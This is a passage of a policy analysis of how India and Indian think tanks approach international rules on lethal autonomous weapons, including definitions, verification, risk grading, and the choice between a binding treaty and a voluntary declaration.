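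Read literally, India's exclusion of uncrewed vehicles would again exempt the Harpy, which has no crew. It would also exempt almost every other autonomous weapon that moves, leaving little except fixed guns. India may mean to exclude only the drones and ground vehicles that carry weapons, not the weapons themselves. It would then be unclear whether the exclusion covers a munition that is itself the aircraft, like the Harpy.

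An exemption for systems already in use with a human in or on the loop would not cover the Harpy when it attacks by itself. The Harpy has been in service for a long time, but nobody supervises it in that mode. The exemption would protect a version whose operator could call off the dive. It also fits badly with India's own complaints about unequal treaties, because it favours countries that already have such weapons in service. India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is similar.

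Each government would apply the regulations according to its own policies, so two countries with identical Harpys could reach different conclusions about whether the rules cover them.

Even if the framework did cover the Harpy, India's prohibition would not apply to it, because a commander can use it lawfully, for example against an air-defence radar far from any town. The Harpy would be subject only to the regulations on use that India wants the GGE to identify.

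The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) uses the usual broad definition of autonomous weapons, which includes the Harpy, and wants legally binding prohibitions and restrictions. In Madhavan's summary, these would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and strictly regulate the rest through limits and human supervision. The Harpy attacks objects and responds to a known kind of signal, so it would probably be restricted rather than prohibited. Armies could keep it under either the Indian or the Red Cross proposal, but only the Red Cross proposal would clearly subject its use to international rules. The two differ more over a drone that targets people. The Red Cross would ban it outright, while India would ban its use only if it could not comply with IHL.

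### Verification

Governments would struggle to check whether others were obeying any of these rules, because autonomy usually lies in software. Panwar writes that the owner can easily switch a weapon from one mode to another, so only the developer or user would know the real level of risk. For example, inspectors might examine a drone that needs an operator's approval before each strike, and a software update the next day could remove that step without changing the hardware.

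Watching a drone in combat might not show whether it attacked autonomously, because an autonomous attack can look just like one that a person ordered. Madhavan gives the Kargu-2 as an example. Inspectors couldn't rely on finding suspicious research either, since the underlying AI has many civilian uses. Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed methods for verifying AI, but these are untested.

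India's record suggests that it would not reject a treaty solely because verification was weak. It has joined the biological weapons convention and CCW protocols, none of which has inspectors. But Madhavan rates the military usefulness of biological weapons as low and that of LAWS as high for states able to build them. Neither of the conventions Pradhan cites as acceptable to India bans a highly useful weapon while giving states almost no way to check on rivals. A broad ban on LAWS would do both, which is a stronger reason for Indian caution than the general appeal to equal obligations.

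### Grading weapons by risk

Panwar wants to replace the single line between LAWS and other weapons with a scale. At the January 2025 seminar, the organisers presented his Risk Hierarchy as a possible framework for governance and regulation, according to MP-IDSA's booklet. It has five levels:

- **unacceptable:** fully autonomous weapons that are nuclear, that hunt people, or that go on learning in critical functions after deployment;
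- **high:** most other fully autonomous weapons, armed swarms, and nuclear weapons with autonomy only in functions such as navigation;
- **medium:** purely defensive autonomous weapons, non-nuclear weapons that need human approval to attack, and the separate sensors and launchers of networked systems;
- **trust requirements:** software that advises commanders on critical decisions, such as options for an attack;
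- **negligible:** other military AI, such as logistics software.

He sorts weapons by their degree of autonomy, destructive power, type of target, offensive or defensive role, and how their sensors, decision-makers and launchers are connected. These give 108 combinations, which he reduces to ten classes. He places more than 25 existing systems on the scale, using public information and some assumptions. This shows that the categories are usable, but it doesn't measure how often any weapon fails. It also relies on judging autonomy from outside, which he considers unreliable.

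Panwar, a retired general, calls his approach effects-based because he ranks weapons by the harm a malfunction could cause. Yet two of the three classes he would ban, weapons that target people and weapons that keep learning, closely match those the Red Cross wants to prohibit. He also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because supervision is difficult in a fast battle, whereas India would exempt such weapons if they are already in use. On both points, his position is closer to the Red Cross's than to the Indian government's.

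The Takshashila Institution brief uses a similar scale but is stricter, placing all fully autonomous lethal weapons in the unacceptable category. India's working paper exempts systems in use from the rules if they are under human oversight. The brief would allow no such exemption and would make oversight a condition of deployment. Weapons that loiter for long periods could not attack autonomously because, as Madhavan's paper explains, the longer and farther a weapon can search, the more wrong targets it may find. On land, operators would have to confirm targets and check whether an enemy was surrendering.

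Panwar's criteria put the Harpy at the high level, where armies could keep it, subject to stringent safeguards. The Takshashila proposal would require an operator to approve the attack, which would end the autonomous mode that makes the Harpy distinctive.

Grading weapons by range and endurance has a practical advantage, because outsiders can estimate both from the hardware. Inspectors could establish that a drone can circle for hours, but they couldn't confirm that it waits for permission to strike. They could therefore use the grading to identify which weapons deserve attention, though it wouldn't prove compliance.

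Panwar mainly hopes that a scale would make agreement easier. He thinks the talks have stalled partly because diplomats discuss all AI-enabled weapons as one category, and he suggests settling the lowest levels first. He has not yet worked out the safeguards for each level. His order would also leave the most dangerous weapons until last, whereas the two-tier approach that India supports starts with the weapons that states should prohibit.

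## Binding treaty or voluntary declaration

Even if governments agreed on which autonomous weapons to prohibit and how to grade the rest, they would still have to decide whether to make the rules legally binding. Most Indian authors who address this want a voluntary text first, and several want a treaty to follow. They assume that governments obey binding rules more reliably but are less willing to accept them.

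### Membership and compliance

Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024) explain in *India’s Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Indian government called a treaty premature because governments were still working out what the technology would do and had no agreed definition of LAWS. On definitions, India cited the UN convention against international terrorism that it proposed in 1996, which the UN has still not adopted because its members cannot agree on what terrorism is. For LAWS, India preferred a political declaration based on the eleven guiding principles, which it expected governments to carry out through their own policies and regulations.

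Six months later Bhatt and Bharadwaj also argued, more generally, that a legally binding instrument improves compliance, but unclear terms may deter states from joining, and lower membership can cancel out the gain in compliance. They therefore suggested a political instrument, agreed in the GGE, as a first step. It would counter the criticism that the group produces nothing, and it might build momentum for a new CCW protocol.

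The terrorism example can also support the opposite conclusion. While India's general convention stalled, governments concluded separate treaties on terrorist bombings in 1997 and the financing of terrorism in 1999 by describing particular acts, and India joined both. A LAWS treaty could likewise name particular weapons, such as those that target people, and leave the general definition for later. Madhavan points out that governments set out to prohibit biological weapons and anti-personnel mines before they had formal definitions of either. The objection is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because the CCW's parties agreed on a text defining LAWS in September 2026.

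Bhatt and Bharadwaj put no numbers on the trade-off, but whether a treaty or a declaration restrains more countries depends on those numbers. Suppose ten countries can build autonomous weapons. If four join a treaty and all obey it, the treaty restrains more countries than a declaration that nine sign but only three follow. With slightly different guesses, the declaration would restrain more. India also has more to fear from some countries than from others, so a treaty with a hundred members but without China would do little for its security.

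The comparison assumes that both texts would contain the same commitments, but drafters can attract members to either one by weakening its commitments. Almost any government could accept the prohibition in India's working paper as binding law, because it adds so little to IHL. A treaty limited to that prohibition might have many members and high compliance but change very little.

### The outer space precedent

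Bhatt and Bharadwaj cite one example of a declaration that became a treaty. A UN committee drafted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, the General Assembly adopted it in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. The treaty kept most of the declaration's principles, including the rule that no country may claim territory in space.

In 1963 only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites, so only they could break the declaration, and both had accepted its content before the vote. Both also told the UN that they intended to respect it. Earlier that autumn each had said that it would not put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the treaty later made this promise binding. Neither could look inside the other's satellites, but neither had much to gain by cheating, because missiles on the ground could already deliver the same warheads.

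LAWS meet few of these conditions. Bhatt and Bharadwaj themselves name seven countries that reportedly invest in autonomous weapons and that have agreed on no rules beyond general principles. The United States and Russia still opposed binding measures in November 2026. Armies also expect much more from autonomous weapons than the superpowers expected from bombs in orbit, so a government has more to gain by breaking its word.

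The precedent also counts against India's demand for definitions first, because the Outer Space Treaty does not say where outer space begins, and governments have never agreed on a boundary. The lack of a boundary has done little harm because satellites fly well above any that has been seriously proposed. With LAWS, however, many of the weapons that matter, such as loitering munitions, are close to the line between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons.

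The space declaration became a treaty in a little over three years. For LAWS, governments adopted the eleven guiding principles by consensus in 2019, and seven years later they had agreed only to develop an instrument, without specifying its status. Bhatt and Bharadwaj could reply that a declaration by governments would carry more weight than principles drafted by a group of experts, and that it would commit governments to specific national measures. This is plausible, but governments that oppose a treaty could also use a declaration to argue that a treaty is no longer needed. The space example doesn't show which would happen, because there was no such group of reluctant powers in 1963.

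### India and the military AI summits

A declaration can accept weaker compliance in return for wider membership only if governments will sign it. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits provide some evidence on whether they will. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits in 2023, and each summit has ended with a voluntary text on military AI in general, of which LAWS are one part.

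More than 50 countries endorsed the first REAIM text, in The Hague, and more than 60 the second, in Seoul in 2024. By late February 2026 only 40 had endorsed the third, from A Coruña in Spain, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Spanish foreign ministry's list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45 countries, with neither China nor the United States among them. About 160 countries belong to the Ottawa Convention on landmines, which is legally binding. Making a text voluntary evidently doesn't guarantee wide membership, even when its commitments are modest.

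Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report, reported that around a third of the countries present signed the A Coruña text. Delegates told her that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant. Countries evidently weigh who sponsors a text as well as what it requires, so the content of this one may not have been what put governments off.

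India is also missing from the Spanish list, which includes Pakistan. According to Bhatt and Bharadwaj, India had not endorsed the 2023 REAIM text, and it had also stayed out of the separate American declaration on military AI launched that year. India's refusal to join the American declaration is harder to explain by content. As Pradhan describes it, the declaration calls for a responsible human chain of command, rigorous testing, senior approval for high-consequence systems, and audits. Much of this resembles the voluntary safeguards in India's own working paper.

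India has accepted non-binding commitments in other settings. It joined the consensus on the eleven principles after chairing much of the work on them. In October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament from the governing party, told the General Assembly's First Committee that India had co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva that June. Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*, a news agency report, says Sehrawat also cited a domestic framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. India wrote that framework for itself, and co-sponsoring a discussion commits a government to very little.

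The most likely explanation is that India will accept voluntary commitments it helped to write in a UN body, but is wary of texts that other governments have drafted and opened for signature. If so, India is more likely to support a GGE declaration than its record at the summits suggests. However, India has also turned down texts with no legal force, so legal form is unlikely to be its main objection to a treaty.

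### Geneva or New York

The choice of forum affects which states join an agreement and how strong it is. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a declaration as well as a treaty. The General Assembly can decide by majority.

Bhatt and Bharadwaj give three reasons why India preferred the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva to the UN General Assembly. The GGE has military, technical and legal expertise, it has years of work to build on, and the major military powers support it. The expertise argument is the weakest, because governments could send the same experts to New York. Bhatt and Bharadwaj add that Assembly resolutions often have no binding effect. That is correct, but the Assembly can also use a resolution to start treaty negotiations or to adopt a finished treaty, which then binds the countries that join.

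That possibility worried Pradhan in May 2025 because many of the Assembly's members favour a ban. She expected a treaty made there to have limited effect, since the major users of a weapon usually stay out of such treaties. India might then be excluded from setting the norms or from technological innovation. She urged India to spend the remaining GGE meetings pushing for a UN-backed political declaration based on the eleven principles, along with confidence-building measures and standards for testing whether autonomous systems comply with IHL. The declaration would establish basic safeguards before the technology matured and leave room for more detailed rules under the CCW later.

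Past treaties support her prediction about membership fairly well. In 2017 a UN conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Arms Trade Treaty is a partial exception. The Assembly adopted it by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. China, India and Russia abstained, and of the three only China has since joined, in 2020. A major power can therefore join a treaty it did not support at first, but it may take years and others may never follow.

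Her fear that India would be excluded from norm-making is less convincing. Every UN member can speak and vote in the General Assembly, so India could still take part, though without a veto. It would miss the drafting only if it chose to stay away, as opponents of the nuclear ban did.

Exclusion from technology is a more realistic danger, although Pradhan doesn't explain how it would happen. Disarmament treaties often forbid members to help anyone make the banned weapon. If a LAWS treaty did the same, members might refuse to sell India some components or to develop weapons with it. How much India lost would depend on which suppliers joined. Of its main arms suppliers, Russia, Israel and the United States oppose a binding instrument, while France supports one within the CCW, according to Madhavan's survey of national positions. A treaty could therefore complicate India's purchases from France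 even if it were too weak to restrain China.

As long as the work stays in Geneva, India keeps its veto, but the United States and Russia also keep theirs, and any of the three could block the declaration Pradhan wants.

### When to seek a treaty

Two Takshashila papers from 2025 go further than Pradhan and set conditions under which India should campaign for a treaty. In June, Madhavan argued that caution and ambiguity were serving India badly and that it should promote its own principles. These include state responsibility, limits on loitering weapons, and keeping LAWS out of nuclear forces entirely. None of them would restrict domestic research. Madhavan argued that once the principles had spread, India should advocate a binding treaty based on them.

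The Takshashila Institution's November 2025 brief proposes an Indian stance in six articles. The first would change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) so that a weapon with human oversight can still count as one and be covered by the rules. Governments currently have an incentive to add a person who gives final approval and then treat the weapon as unregulated. The sixth article would have India advocate a binding instrument once countries have widely adopted the other principles.

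In the brief, the move to a treaty depends only on the spread of norms. Madhavan adds another condition. She expects binding measures to develop only after militaries have used lethal autonomous weapons systems and other AI-based capabilities extensively in combat. Until then, she writes, India should keep calling such measures premature.

That condition is closer to being met than it was in 2025. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, probably the first such deaths. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets within an area people had selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to such weapons. But a few incidents are not extensive use, and Madhavan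 doesn't say how much use would be enough.

Waiting until autonomous weapons have been used in combat before restricting them also carries a risk that Madhavan doesn't consider. She argues that governments restrict weapons when the horror outweighs the military advantage. Extensive use could produce an atrocity that moves governments to act, but it could also convince armies that they can't do without the weapons, especially since they would have bought stockpiles and trained soldiers to rely on them by then. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, though Madhavan would answer that those lasers had little military value.

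She concedes that measures in the voluntary stage will probably be vague and that powerful states may apply them differently to weaker ones. She suggests that they could even discourage less powerful countries from developing LAWS. She therefore wants India to insist on wording that leaves little room for discrimination. But she expects the major powers to resist precise wording, and if India could obtain it, one of the main objections to a treaty would disappear.

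Calls for Indian leadership grew in the autumn of 2026, though the legal form of any rules remained largely unclear. In September, Sujan Chinoy, the director general of MP-IDSA, spoke at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing. He said that AI was shortening the time for decisions and creating vulnerabilities that required urgent global norms, according to PTI's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). Chinoy wanted norms before deployment, a different order from Madhavan's, but such norms need not be legally binding. His deputy, Ajey Lele, had predicted in February that norms for AI in general would emerge slowly and voluntarily, according to MP-IDSA's *Ajey Lele’s Article ‘4th Artificial Intelligence (AI) summit’* (2026).

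*Rules about LAWS*, a Hindustan Times opinion article of 22 October 2026, calls for India to "lead from the front" by working with like-minded countries on a consensus-based global framework. Such a framework could be a treaty or a declaration. Working with like-minded countries is also in tension with seeking global consensus, because a like-minded group can agree quickly, whereas a global consensus has to include governments that don't want binding rules.

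### The case for binding rules now

Few Indian authors want their country to back a treaty immediately. Pooja Arora, a doctoral candidate at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, makes the clearest case in The Sunday Guardian's *New arms race*. She wants a legal framework before the weapons spread, and she wants India to propose it. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes, would receive reports on autonomous weapons, review them against agreed rules such as meaningful human control, and investigate unlawful harm. (Varada Arora, the legal scholar who criticises India's reliance on existing law, is a different author, and her criticism is not in itself a call for a treaty.)

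Pooja Arora argues that India could make the rules reflect the security concerns of developing and non-Western states by taking the lead. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lends this argument some support. The treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had tested by the end of 1966, and India first tested in 1974. Rules written after a few armies have fielded a weapon are likely to protect those armies, so a country that is behind has a reason to settle the terms early. But India took part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still didn't get the terms it wanted. India can also influence the present text in the GGE without promising to accept a treaty, though a government that offers to be bound has more to bargain with.

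She also expects inspections to ease India's worries about an "opaque Chinese autonomous arsenal". This is the most attractive part of her proposal but also the least developed. Nuclear inspectors measure scarce physical material, and she concedes that AI is harder to monitor. Her agency would test weapons or review their programming by mutual agreement, so China and India would both have to open their military software to inspectors. India admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention but keeps them out of its military nuclear sites, and it would probably treat the code in a front-line weapon more like those sites.

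The argument about armed groups best fits India's stated concerns about terrorism. A treaty can require member states to control exports, guard their stocks and prosecute suppliers, even though it can't bind militant groups themselves.

Existing controls already restrict the spread of some of this technology. Pradhan lists several, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose strictest category covers drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A militant group would more likely use a small drone, far below that threshold, with software adapted from civilian products. Neither a treaty nor a declaration would easily stop that. Export-control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement are voluntary, so governments can coordinate their controls without a treaty. But China and Pakistan don't belong to Wassenaar, and a binding protocol would place legal duties on them if both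 accepted it.

A 2001 Security Council resolution already legally obliges Pakistan not to arm terrorists. A declaration on LAWS would add only a political promise, whereas a protocol could add specific duties on transfers and storage. India's preference for voluntary measures would therefore, on the one subject where it asks for other governments to be held accountable, leave it with a weaker means of doing so.
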